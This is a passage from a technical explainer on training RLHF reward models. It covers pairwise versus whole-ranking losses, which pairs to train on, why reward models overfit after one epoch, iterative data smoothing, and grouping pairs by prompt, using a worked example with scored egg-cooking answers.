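How serious this is depends on the labelers. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the rankings of new labelers almost as well as those of the labelers they were trained on, which suggests that the labelers' tastes were broadly similar. But all the labelers were hired for the job, so the result is weak evidence about the public's tastes.

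### Does only the order matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model does more than necessary. Picking the best of many answers requires only their order, so any change to the scores that preserves the order leads to the same choice. They therefore propose a simpler method that ignores the pairing. It labels each answer "won" or "lost", trains an ordinary classifier to predict that label, and uses the classifier's log odds as the score.

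Over 12,000 training runs compared the Bradley-Terry model with a classifier on questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with errors added at rates from 5% to 38%, and each trained model picked the answer it scored highest out of 500. The classifier usually picked better answers, and its results worsened less as errors increased. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but human labels probably contain more errors than that, which favors the classifier. However, these were small models that took fixed internal vectors as input, so the result may not hold when training changes the whole network.

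Picking the best of 500 answers requires only their order, but policy training depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In the formula for the best policy, with β set to 1, a one-point lead for answer A over answer B multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by 2.7, and a two-point lead multiplies them by 7.4. Two reward models that put every answer in the same order can therefore train quite different policies.

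## How does one ranking of K answers become training data?

The pairwise logit loss compares two answers at a time, so developers split each ranking into pairs before training. A ranking of K answers gives K(K - 1)/2 pairs, one for each way of choosing two answers. Four answers give 6 pairs, and nine give 36.

Ouyang and colleagues had four to nine ranked answers for each of 33,207 training prompts, which gave them roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. A labeler who ranks nine answers instead of four reads a little over twice as much and produces six times as many pairs. But many of those pairs share an answer, so they provide less than six times as much information.

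### The loss for one ranking

With the egg answers scored 2, 1, 0.5 and -0.5 as before, the ranking A, B, C, D splits into these six pairs:

| Pair | Score difference | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 82% | 0.201 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 92% | 0.079 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.201 |
| C over D | 1 | 73% | 0.313 |

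The mean loss is 0.264. The model orders every pair correctly, so all of this loss comes from its limited confidence. The pair B and C, whose scores differ by only half a point, accounts for 30% of the total.

For the whole dataset, Ouyang and colleagues write the loss as

loss = -1/(K choose 2) × E[log σ(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other answer, and "K choose 2" equals K(K - 1)/2. E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. Taken literally, the formula divides by the number of pairs twice, since an average over comparisons already divides by their number. It also has a single K outside the average, although K varied from prompt to prompt. The accompanying text clarifies that all pairs from one prompt form a single element of a batch, so training averages the losses within each prompt and then averages over prompts.

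Every prompt therefore has the same weight, no matter how many answers the labeler ranked. A pair from a nine-answer ranking gets 1/36 of its prompt's weight, and a pair from a four-answer ranking gets 1/6. If all pairs in the dataset counted equally, a prompt with nine answers would have six times the influence of a prompt with four.

Ouyang and colleagues put 64 prompts in each batch, so each gradient update used at most 2,304 pairs, and a pass over the training set took about 519 updates. Keeping a prompt's pairs in the same update prevented the overfitting they had seen when they shuffled the pairs.

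Their labelers first rated each answer separately, then ranked them all, and were encouraged to mark ties between answers of similar quality. Training dropped the tied pairs. If the labeler had tied B and C, five pairs would remain, with an average loss of 0.222. Dividing the total loss by the original six, as the printed formula implies, would give 0.185. The remaining pairs still push B and C toward the same score, because both lost to A and both beat D.

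### Predicted wins minus actual wins

Adding up the pulls from all the pairs shows what a ranking does to each score. Let p be the model's predicted probability that A beats some other answer. If A won that pair, the gradient on A's score is p - 1. If A lost it, the gradient is p. Summed over A's pairs, the p terms give the number of wins the model expected, and the -1 terms subtract the wins A actually had. The same holds for every answer:

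gradient on a score = (predicted wins - actual wins) / number of pairs

Training moves each score against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score. The last column of the table shows the gradients for a model that gives all four answers the same score, as an untrained model roughly does.

| Answer | Actual wins | Predicted wins at 2, 1, 0.5, -0.5 | Gradient | Gradient at equal scores |
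|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.47 | -0.088 | -0.25 |
| B | 2 | 1.71 | -0.049 | -0.083 |
| C | 1 | 1.29 | 0.049 | 0.083 |
| D | 0 | 0.53 | 0.088 | 0.25 |

When four ranked answers have equal scores, the model predicts 1.5 wins for each. The best answer has three wins and the worst has none, so both differ from the prediction by 1.5. The middle two differ by only 0.5, so the gradient is three times as large for the best and worst scores. With nine answers, the model predicts four wins each. The fifth-ranked answer has exactly four, so the gradient for its score is initially zero.

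The model fits best when its predicted number of wins for each answer equals the actual number. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) describes conditions of this kind as matching ranks. An answer's rank is K minus its wins, so a model that predicts the right number of wins also predicts the right average rank.

A single ranking can't satisfy this condition. A won all three of its pairs, and the model's predicted wins for A can approach three but never reach it, so the loss keeps pushing A's score up and D's down. Zhao and Xia (2018) prove in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* that the best-fitting scores are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Chess results contain such chains because weaker players sometimes beat stronger ones, but here D beat nothing, so no chain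 leads from D to A. Reward model datasets rarely contain several rankings of the same answers, so the scores have to be limited in other ways, mainly by the weights that all answers share and by stopping training early.

### How much does a ranking tell the model?

Nine answers have 9! = 362,880 possible orders. If all are equally likely, the labeler's ranking provides log₂(9!) = 18.5 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and 36 unrelated comparisons could provide 36 bits. The ranking provides less than 18.5 bits when part of the order is predictable, for example when one egg recipe gives a cooking time of two minutes and will probably be ranked low.

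Much of the difference arises because a ranking can't contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Six yes-or-no labels on the egg answers have 64 possible combinations, but only 24 correspond to a ranking, and the other 40 contain a circle. If the ranking is A, B, C, D, the three neighboring pairs, A over B, B over C and C over D, imply the other three. With nine answers, the 8 neighboring pairs imply the remaining 28.

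Pairs that share an answer are also correlated before anyone knows the full order. Suppose answers A, B and C are equally good, so A beats B half the time. If the labeler has already ranked A above C, the chance that A also beats B rises to two thirds, because the labeler probably saw A favorably. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) point out in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* that pairs with no answer in common, such as A-B and C-D, are independent under the Plackett-Luce model. Nine answers contain at most four pairs that share no answer with one another.

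The pairwise loss ignores these correlations. If all four egg answers have the same score, each of the 24 possible orders has a probability of 1/24. Multiplying the six pairwise probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/64 instead, because the product also gives probability to the 40 circular outcomes, which no ranking can produce. Statisticians call such a product a composite likelihood, meaning that each factor is the correct probability of one pair but the product isn't the probability of the ranking.

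### A loss for the whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model gives a ranking a proper probability by treating it as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the answers still available. For the egg answers:

- A is chosen from all four with probability 0.598.
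- B is chosen from B, C and D with probability 0.547.
- C is chosen from C and D with probability 0.731.

The product, 0.239, is the probability of the order A, B, C, D. The whole-ranking loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 1.43. With only two answers, the whole-ranking loss is the same as the pairwise logit loss.

When there are more answers, the two losses still imply the same probability for each pair. For example, the Plackett-Luce probabilities of the 12 orders that put A before B add up to 73%, which is the Bradley-Terry prediction for A and B alone. So if labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model, splitting their rankings into pairs can recover the right scores, even though the pairs are correlated.

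However, the losses push the scores in different proportions. At equal scores, the whole-ranking gradients on A, B, C and D are -0.75, -0.42, 0.08 and 1.08, so that loss pushes D down more strongly than it pushes A up. This is because the model assumes Gumbel errors, which have a long right tail. A mediocre answer can come first through one large positive error, but large negative errors are rare, so coming last is stronger evidence about an answer than coming first.

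Both losses need only one score per answer. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) notes that splitting a ranking into pairs saves no computation when labelers give the full order explicitly. It does save computation for some incomplete rankings. If a labeler reveals only which item came tenth, for example, the exact likelihood has to sum over every possible order of the nine items above it.

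### What does splitting cost?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two losses in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They proved that both lead to the true reward function as the number of rankings grows. Their error bound for each loss is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving the bound takes four times as many rankings.

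The whole-ranking loss has a smaller asymptotic variance than the pairwise loss, so its estimates scatter less around the truth once there are many rankings. This is a general property of losses built on the full probability of the data. For smaller datasets, the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove is worse for the whole-ranking loss as K increases, but they attribute that to a loose proof.

They also ran a simulation in which three random numbers described each answer and the true reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. They fitted the weights with each loss, using between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine answers. The error fell for both losses as they added rankings. The whole-ranking loss had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew, and its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four.

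In the simplest case, where all the answers are equally good, their variance formulas imply that splitting each ranking into pairs takes about 6% more rankings to reach the same precision with four answers, and 14% more with nine. The formulas also imply that, because the pairs overlap, the 6 pairs from a ranking of four answers carry about as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry about as much as 11.

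Other theoretical work also finds that splitting rankings into pairs causes only a modest loss of accuracy. Hajek and colleagues studied a setting where each item has a true score and each user ranks a random selection of items. Splitting into all pairs and using the whole-ranking loss both came within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible error. Han and Xu proved that both approaches recover the true scores even when the rankings differ in length, as they did at OpenAI.

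Zhu and colleagues' result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which amounts to freezing the layers beneath the scalar head. Developers seldom do this. The second, which the variance comparison needs, is that there are far more rankings than adjustable weights, which isn't true for a network with billions of parameters. The theorem is a good reason to try the whole-ranking loss, but it doesn't show how much a real reward model would gain.

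The second assumption is that labelers choose exactly as the Plackett-Luce model describes. Under that model, the odds between two answers never depend on which other answers are present, a condition known as Luce's choice axiom. Near-copies violate this condition. Suppose the labeler prefers A to B 73% of the time, and the language model then produces a second answer that differs from A by one comma. The labeler should still rank B first 27% of the time, but the Plackett-Luce model treats the copy as a separate option and lowers B's chance of ranking first to 16%.

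The pairwise loss handles this case better because it needs only the probability for each separate pair to be right. Scores of 2 for A, 2 for its copy and 1 for B correctly predict that A and the copy each beat B 73% of the time and beat each other equally often. Answers sampled from one language model can easily be this similar, so the small loss of precision from splitting the ranking into pairs may be worth accepting.

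A model with wrong assumptions can still be useful when data are scarce. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) compares a Plackett-Luce model with linear scores to a more flexible method, on simulated rankings whose true scores were not linear. The Plackett-Luce model did better with 500 rankings, but the flexible method did better on all four measures with 10,000.

### Which pairs can developers leave out?

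Training only on neighboring pairs gives the wrong scores, even though those pairs imply all the others. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*. They studied which subsets of pairs are consistent, meaning that the estimated scores approach the true ones as rankings accumulate. Neighboring pairs are consistent only if all the items are equally good.

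Two answers are more likely to be neighbors in a ranking when the labeler happened to see them as close. If the egg scores are the true ones and labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model, A beats D in 92% of all rankings, but in only 79% of the rankings where they are neighbors. Treating those cases as ordinary comparisons makes the learned gap too small. The neighboring pairs determine the whole ranking, but a training method can use that information correctly only if it accounts for why they were neighbors.

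Azari Soufiani and colleagues used a method that matches observed and predicted win rates instead of minimizing the log loss. In simulations with up to 1,000 rankings of ten items, using all pairs did about as well as fitting the whole ranking, and using neighboring pairs did worse. On 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, neighboring pairs again did worse than all pairs, but fitting the whole ranking did best. The comparison between whole-ranking fitting and all pairs is uneven there, because the "true" sushi scores came from fitting whole rankings and the Plackett-Luce model doesn't describe those data well.

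Zhao and Xia worked out exactly which subsets of pairs are consistent for the pairwise log loss. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a developer who compares an answer with any answer ranked below it must compare it with all of them and give those pairs the same weight, though the weight may differ between positions. If the labeler's errors are normally distributed instead, the developer must use all pairs with equal weight.

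| Pairs used in training | Plackett-Luce choices | Normally distributed errors |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | Consistent | Consistent |
| All pairs, weight depends on the winner's position | Consistent | Not consistent |
| Only pairs that include the top answer | Consistent | Not consistent |
| Only neighboring pairs | Not consistent, unless all answers are equally good | Not consistent |

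OpenAI's equal weighting within each prompt is therefore the safe choice for a developer who doesn't know how labelers' errors are distributed, but it isn't the most precise if the Plackett-Luce model holds. Khetan and Oh recommend dividing each pair's weight by the number of answers ranked below the winner. A's three wins over the other egg answers would count for a third each, B's two wins for a half each, and C's single win in full, so each step of the Plackett-Luce process would have the same total weight.

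They tested this on 128,000 simulated rankings, each listing the top items among 128 drawn from a pool of 1,024. The reweighted pairs matched the accuracy of the whole-ranking loss, and equally weighted pairs did worse. The gain would be smaller for rankings as short as OpenAI's. With nine equally good answers, the variance formulas imply that reweighting would reduce the extra rankings needed from 14% to about 3%.

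Ties complicate the case for using every available pair. Suppose the labeler ranks A first, ties B and C, and ranks D last. Dropping the tied pair leaves B compared with D but not with C, which breaks the rule that an answer must be compared with everything below it. Khetan and Oh warn that for such partial rankings, weighting all the remaining pairs equally is inconsistent, however much data there is. The consistent choice would be to keep only A's three pairs and discard the wins of B and C over D.

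Their proof assumes that the positions of the ties are fixed in advance, while OpenAI's labelers marked ties wherever answers seemed similar. Dropping ties may therefore slightly bias the InstructGPT loss, but the theory doesn't establish the size of the bias. Discarding the extra pairs could do more harm than the bias when there are few rankings, since Khetan and Oh found that inconsistent estimates can have lower error in that case.

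## Why do reward models get worse after one pass over the data?

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model for a single epoch, or one pass over the data, because more epochs quickly overfitted it and clearly raised its loss on held-out rankings. They give no figures for the increase. Other settings mattered much less. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference. The reward models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) were also trained for one epoch and worked at learning rates across a twentyfold range.

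OpenAI's two earlier projects, on writing style and on summaries, had also trained their reward models for one epoch. In the first, Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network as both reward model and policy. The policy needed two million training episodes, but the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. Keeping the reward model accurate through all that policy training would have meant repeating its labels many times and overfitting, so they used separate networks.

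Later developers ran into the same problem. When Cohere trained a reward model for its 2025 language model Command A, performance collapsed on the second epoch, which the company attributes to memorization. Cohere instead trained the model on a dataset of about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on another of about 350,000 high-quality ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, states that one epoch gave better results than longer training for a reward model with 72 billion parameters.

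*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports this decline in 1-billion-parameter reward models trained for three epochs on two collections of human preferences. Between the first and third epochs, held-out accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM, which has about 58,000 pairs, and from 72% to 69% on Community, which has 137,000. Held-out loss was also lowest after one epoch. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1%, so collecting new labels helps more than repeating old ones.

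### Reward models that tolerate more epochs

Other experiments found little or no harm from extra passes. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to the RewardBench test, researchers trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, and eight of the 18 best had trained for two. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how reward models favor long answers, accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall significantly after five epochs. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for eight epochs on labels that record how strongly a person prefers one answer.

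These results conflict with OpenAI's less than they seem to. All three projects judged their models by accuracy, which doesn't measure overconfidence, while Ouyang and colleagues saw the deterioration in the validation loss. Selecting the best models also hides some of the damage. Afsharrad and colleagues kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best validation accuracy, so the finished models may have seen the data fewer than eight times. Each of the 18 models in *RewardBench 2* was the best of several runs with different settings, which shows that two epochs can work but not that a second epoch usually helps.

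The size of the model or the dataset doesn't explain the disagreement. Reward models with 1 billion, 6 billion and 72 billion parameters got worse with extra epochs, but some at sizes in between tolerated them. Cohere had millions of examples and still saw a collapse, while one of the datasets in *A Long Way to Go* had only 18,000. Training fewer weights doesn't reliably prevent the decline either. Verhoeven and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here about 2% of the total. Earlier studies found that models trained this way memorize less, but theirs still declined after one epoch.

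The source of the labels may matter more. GPT-4o, a language model, labeled the 270,000 pairs in the larger of the two datasets behind *RewardBench 2*. Its choices are probably more consistent than those of many different people, which would leave the reward model fewer odd labels to memorize. Nobody in these projects tested this by training on the same pairs with both kinds of label.

Developers also follow the one-epoch rule by convention, without testing it. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains reward models on yes-or-no judgments about specific qualities of an answer, cites earlier papers for the claim that Bradley-Terry models overfit beyond one epoch. It trains all its scalar models for one epoch and its judge models for three.

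Unlike reward models, models that write text can keep improving over repeated passes through the data, even after their validation loss starts to rise. Ouyang and colleagues trained their demonstration model for 16 epochs. Its validation loss began to rise after the first, but later epochs still improved its answers, as measured by reward model scores and human ratings. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions. After 16 epochs, the model had memorized its examples almost perfectly and its validation loss had risen substantially, but it solved more problems than before.

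A likely reason is that overconfidence does less harm when a model generates text than when it scores text. A text model that gives its most likely next word a probability of 99% instead of 70% often writes the same sentence. But a reward model's confidence is the gap between two scores, and policy training uses the size of that gap.

### Why the scores keep growing

A reward model that orders all its training pairs correctly can always lower its loss by spreading the scores further apart. The egg answers, scored 2, 1, 0.5 and -0.5, have a mean loss of 0.264. Doubling every score reduces the loss to 0.112, and multiplying every score by ten reduces it to 0.001. The order stays the same, so the model has learned nothing more about the answers. Doubling the weights of the scalar head is enough to double every score difference. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite scores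 minimize it.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove a version of this for graded labels. Their method learns boundaries between grades such as "slightly better" and "better", and they prove the result by multiplying the scores and the boundaries by the same number. In their training runs, the boundaries kept growing until the researchers added a penalty on large values.

A strict ranking never contradicts itself, so the labels for one prompt don't limit this growth. The pairs that the model orders wrongly do, because widening a gap in the wrong direction raises the loss. Suppose a model orders 70% of its training pairs correctly and gives every pair the same gap. Its training loss is lowest when that gap is 0.85, which means it predicts each preference with 70% confidence. If the model then memorizes most of the pairs it had wrong and orders 99% of them all correctly, the best gap rises to 4.6,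 or 99% confidence. If it still orders only 70% of held-out pairs correctly, its held-out loss more than doubles.

This explains why reward models usually start to get worse in the second epoch. In the first, the model predicts the label of each pair before training on that pair, so memorizing labels doesn't help yet. It can help in the second, when the same pairs return. If the pairs are shuffled, the same answers return even within the first epoch. Verhoeven and colleagues saw the training loss drop sharply at the start of each new epoch, and the drops continued in the five runs they extended to ten epochs. They take this as a sign that the models had memorized the data.

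To find out which pairs the models memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each collection, leaving each pair out of the training data for five of them. A pair counts as memorized if the models that trained on it give its label a much higher probability than the models that didn't. Memorization was strongest for easy pairs, where people had rated one answer far above the other. The models became very confident about such pairs if they had trained on them, but were hardly better at recognizing a clear preference in new pairs. The researchers conclude that the models memorize pairs they already get right because they can safely widen the gap between the two answers' scores. The loss for PRISM included a term for the size of the preference, which may have added to the effect. However, the size of the preference also strongly predicted memorization on Community, where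 the loss had no such term.

The reward models also memorized exceptions. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to recognize the style of the ones people usually liked. When a generally weaker language model had written the preferred answer, the reward models were moderately less accurate on training pairs and much less accurate on new ones.

Very large gaps appear in practice. Afsharrad and colleagues tested an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, where it ordered 433 pairs wrongly. The average gap in those pairs was 3.8 points, so the model typically gave the wrong answer a probability of about 98%, and some gaps were as large as 20. Their method made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5. Part of that improvement probably comes from its penalty on the boundaries, which keeps the scores on a smaller scale.

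Giving the loss a finite minimum isn't enough to prevent overfitting. Cohere set the target for its most reliable labels at 0.999 instead of 1, so the loss for such a pair is lowest at a gap of 6.9 points and rises beyond it. A model that reached this gap on every training pair would still be much too confident on new pairs.

### One label against a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses a small example to show how much damage one label can do. Suppose answer X has a true score of 1, and answers Y and Z have true scores of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labelers prefer X to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares X with Y 1,000 times but X with Z only once.

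X wins about 731 of its thousand comparisons with Y, give or take 14, so the fitted gap between their scores is within about 0.07 of its true value, 1. X and Z are compared only once. If X wins, the loss keeps falling as X's score rises without limit above Z's. There is a 27% chance that Z wins instead, and then Z's score rises without limit above X's, even though X is the better answer.

The table shows the gap between X and Z as training widens it in the direction of that one label. The held-out loss is the average over many new comparisons of X with Z.

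| Learned gap | Training loss | Held-out loss if X won | Held-out loss if Z won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.582 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.665 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.35 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.69 | 7.31 |

If Z won, widening the gap always makes predictions worse. The error also carries over to the policy, which learns to produce Z because Z has the highest score. If X won, training helps until the gap reaches its true value and does harm after that. So a model can overfit to a label that isn't misleading if that label is the only evidence about an answer.

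If the mix of comparisons is fixed, collecting more data solves the problem, because Z eventually appears often enough. Zhu and colleagues prove that more data doesn't solve it if the rare comparison becomes rarer as the dataset grows. In their example, each of the dataset's n comparisons is between X and Z with probability 1/n. For any n above 500, the chance that this comparison occurs exactly once is at least 36%, and when it does, Z wins at least 26% of the time. So for any such n, there is at least a 9% chance that fully fitted scores have an arbitrarily large held-out loss.

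In preference datasets for language models, most answers appear in only one ranking, so the data resemble the comparison of X with Z more than that of X with Y. But the example gives each answer its own adjustable score, while a reward model calculates all its scores with shared weights. A wrong label on one egg recipe can't raise that recipe's score much without affecting similar recipes, at least until training picks out some detail that distinguishes it. Zhu and colleagues call such uneven data the root cause of overfitting. They prove this for separate scores, and it remains a plausible explanation for a large network.

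### What one step of training learns

Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation of why stopping early works. They start with equal scores for all answers and take a single gradient step on the whole dataset. At equal scores, the model predicts that every answer will win half its comparisons. The gradient depends on the difference between actual and predicted wins, so each answer's new score is proportional to its wins minus its losses.

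In the unlucky case where Z won, X has 731 wins and 270 losses, a balance of +461. Z has one win and no losses, a balance of +1, and Y has a balance of -462. One step therefore puts X first, as it should, while complete training would put Z first. An answer with only one comparison can't have a balance above +1, so one step can't put it ahead of an answer with hundreds more wins than losses.

The scores after one step are still poor estimates. Y and Z are equally good, but Y scores far below Z only because labelers compared Y with X a thousand times. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that one step may leave the scores far from their true values.

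The theorem also applies only loosely to a reward model. OpenAI's single epoch consisted of about 519 updates, not one. Every answer in a ranking is compared the same number of times, so wins minus losses gives the same order as the ranking. The parallel is more useful for features that many answers share. A fault such as a wrong cooking time may count against answers in thousands of pairs, so the model can learn it in a short training run. The same run only slightly raises the reward for an odd phrase that occurs in one winning answer, but repeated epochs give the model time to learn to favor that phrase too.

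### Letting the labels drift

Stopping early also limits what the model can learn from the well-supported comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose iterative data smoothing, which continues training but changes the labels along the way. A label starts at 1 if the first answer in a pair won and at 0 if it lost. After each epoch, the program moves every label toward the model's own prediction:

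new label = (1 - β) × old label + β × predicted probability

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how far the labels move. The experiments with language models used 0.7. Suppose a pair's label is 1 and the model, after one epoch, gives that outcome a probability of 60%. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The loss for this pair is now lowest when the scores differ by 0.94, so the next epoch doesn't keep pushing them apart beyond that. If the model had given the outcome only 20%, the new label would be 0.44, which slightly favors the response the labeler rejected.

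The method depends on scores and labels changing at different speeds. When the dataset contains many comparisons of the same two answers, their scores quickly settle near the observed win rate, before the labels change much. When it contains only one, the scores hardly move, and the model still predicts about 50%. The label then drifts toward 0.5, and the scores stay close together. With suitable step sizes, the model learns from pairs with many comparisons and is barely affected by pairs with only one.

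Training with smoothed labels still has to be stopped early. Zhu and colleagues prove that the labels and scores both stop changing only when all scores are equal and all labels are 0.5, so training forever would erase everything the model had learned. They also tried a variant that keeps the original labels and gives less weight to pairs with uncertain predictions. With unlimited data, this variant would leave the true scores unchanged once it reached them, but in preliminary experiments it did worse and also overfitted.

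Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, using only one random seed. Ordinary training overfitted, while with smoothing the held-out loss fell until it leveled off. A third method, which lowers the scores of rarely compared options, also overfitted.

They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs, while smoothing continued to lower the held-out loss. Larger models gained more from the later epochs, possibly because their predictions made better labels. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training hardly reduced accuracy, so the severity of the problem depends on the data.

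Zhu and colleagues also trained policies on the reward models, using the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss for each method. The policies trained with smoothed reward models did better on both datasets. This suggests that smoothing has a benefit beyond early stopping, since choosing the checkpoint this way in effect stopped the ordinary reward models early too.

Two features of the experiments favor the method. First, the labels came from a reward model instead of people. This model, which had 6 billion parameters and was trained on the same collection, scored the answers, and the program drew each label at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. The same reward model then judged the policies. Second, the program returned to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of labels could otherwise spoil the model being trained. This limits overfitting by itself,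 so the changing labels may not fully explain the steady decline in loss.

The simulated labels matter more for practical use. Their errors are random, so averaging over many pairs removes them. People also make systematic errors, which Zhu and colleagues mention as another possible cause of overfitting. If labelers favor long answers, the reward model learns to predict that preference, and smoothing would move the remaining labels toward it.

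## Why does grouping all pairs from one prompt reduce overfitting?

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model on the same pairs in two ways. When they shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, pairs from one ranking usually fell into different updates, and the model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Grouping all the pairs from a prompt into one update and averaging their losses prevented this overfitting, and the model achieved "much improved validation accuracy and log loss".

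"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports in one paragraph and a footnote that grouping pairs by prompt improved validation accuracy and log loss. It gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also omits the batch size, learning rate and number of updates for the run that shuffled pairs from all prompts together. The improvement in accuracy suggests that shuffling did more than make the model overconfident, since overconfidence alone would have affected only the log loss. Both runs used the same pairs, so the result is about batching. It doesn't show that labelers should rank nine answers instead of four, or that training on more pairs from each prompt is always better.

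### An answer that keeps coming back

If a prompt has four answers, A, B, C and D, then A appears in three pairs, one with each of the others. With K answers, each appears in K - 1 pairs, so with nine answers each appears in eight. Shuffling the pairs spreads those eight over different updates, so the model trains on the same answer eight separate times in one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues reason that this repetition within an epoch causes overfitting in the same way as training for extra epochs.

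Shuffled training is only loosely comparable to training for extra epochs. A second epoch repeats the same pairs with the same labels, while shuffled training shows response A again in a pair with a different response. Memorizing A's earlier results still helps predict the next one, because when both labels come from one ranking, A is more likely to rank above B if it ranks above C.

The clues get stronger as the model sees more of the ranking's pairs. The earlier pairs determine the last pair's label unless its two answers are neighbors in the ranking. With nine answers, 28 of the 36 pairs are not neighbors, so the last label is determined 78% of the time. A model that memorized every earlier label and guessed when those labels didn't determine the last one would get 89% of these last pairs right without learning anything about the quality of the answers. With four answers, it would get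 75% right. A real model won't memorize this well in one pass, but even partly remembering which answers have been winning lowers the training loss.

During the first epoch, grouped training prevents the model from relying on remembered labels, because the model scores all nine answers before it has trained on any label from their ranking. In later epochs it can rely on labels it has already seen, and OpenAI's grouped model overfitted then too.

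A labeler's mistakes also repeat under shuffling. Suppose the labeler misreads "two minutes" in answer D as "twelve minutes" and ranks D first. All three of D's pairs are then wrong in the same direction. Shuffled training uses them in three separate updates, and the later ones reinforce what the model learned from the first. Ouyang and colleagues describe this kind of dependence only in general terms, saying that comparisons are "very correlated within each labeling task".

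### Fewer runs of the network

Grouping also saves computation. Comparing two answers takes two forward passes, which are runs of the network over a text. Nine answers form 36 pairs, so shuffled training needs 72 forward passes. Grouped training needs only nine, because it scores each answer once and reuses the scores for all 36 comparisons.

| Answers ranked (K) | Pairs | Forward passes, shuffled | Forward passes, grouped |
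|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 6 |
| 9 | 36 | 72 | 9 |

Grouping the pairs reduces the number of forward passes by a factor of K - 1, which is also the number of updates each answer enters under shuffling. Ouyang and colleagues count one forward pass per pair under shuffling, or 36 for nine answers. That figure is right if scoring both answers in a pair counts as a single pass. If scoring each answer counts as a pass, shuffling takes 72 passes and grouping takes nine, so the saving is twice as large.

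Storing scores can't save a shuffled run the extra work, because each update changes the network's weights and the stored score is out of date when the same answer appears in a later pair. If all 33,207 training prompts had nine answers, one pass would take about 2.4 million answer evaluations with shuffling and 300,000 with grouping. Developers would have a good reason to group pairs even if grouping had no effect on overfitting.

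### The same gradient in different steps

Grouping doesn't change the total gradient as long as the model's weights stay fixed and all pairs count equally, because the total is a sum over pairs. With the egg answers scored 2, 1, 0.5 and -0.5, the gradients on A's score from its three wins are -0.269, -0.182 and -0.076. They add up to -0.527 whether they come from one batch or three. Grouped training divides this sum by the six pairs, which gives -0.088.

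The two methods differ because the weights change during training. Suppose each egg answer has its own adjustable score, all four scores start at zero, and the step size is 1. The table shows the scores after the model has trained on all six pairs once.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time, starting with A's pairs | 1.17 | 0.45 | -0.36 | -1.26 |
| All six gradients added, one step | 1.50 | 0.50 | -0.50 | -1.50 |
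| All six gradients averaged, one step | 0.25 | 0.08 | -0.08 | -0.25 |

Updating on one pair at a time moves the scores less than adding up the pairs' gradients, because each pair's gradient is smaller once earlier pairs have separated the answers. Averaging the gradients gives by far the smallest step. So when every answer has a separate score, splitting a ranking across updates isn't harmful in itself, and step size matters much more. This example leaves out that a real reward model can also learn to recognize a text it has seen before.

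Grouping may have changed the step size, which matters for interpreting OpenAI's result. The next table compares the published batch of 64 prompts with two possible shuffled runs, assuming nine answers for every prompt.

| Batch | Updates in one pass | Weight of one pair in its update | Answers scored per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 shuffled pairs | about 18,700 | 1/64 | 128 |
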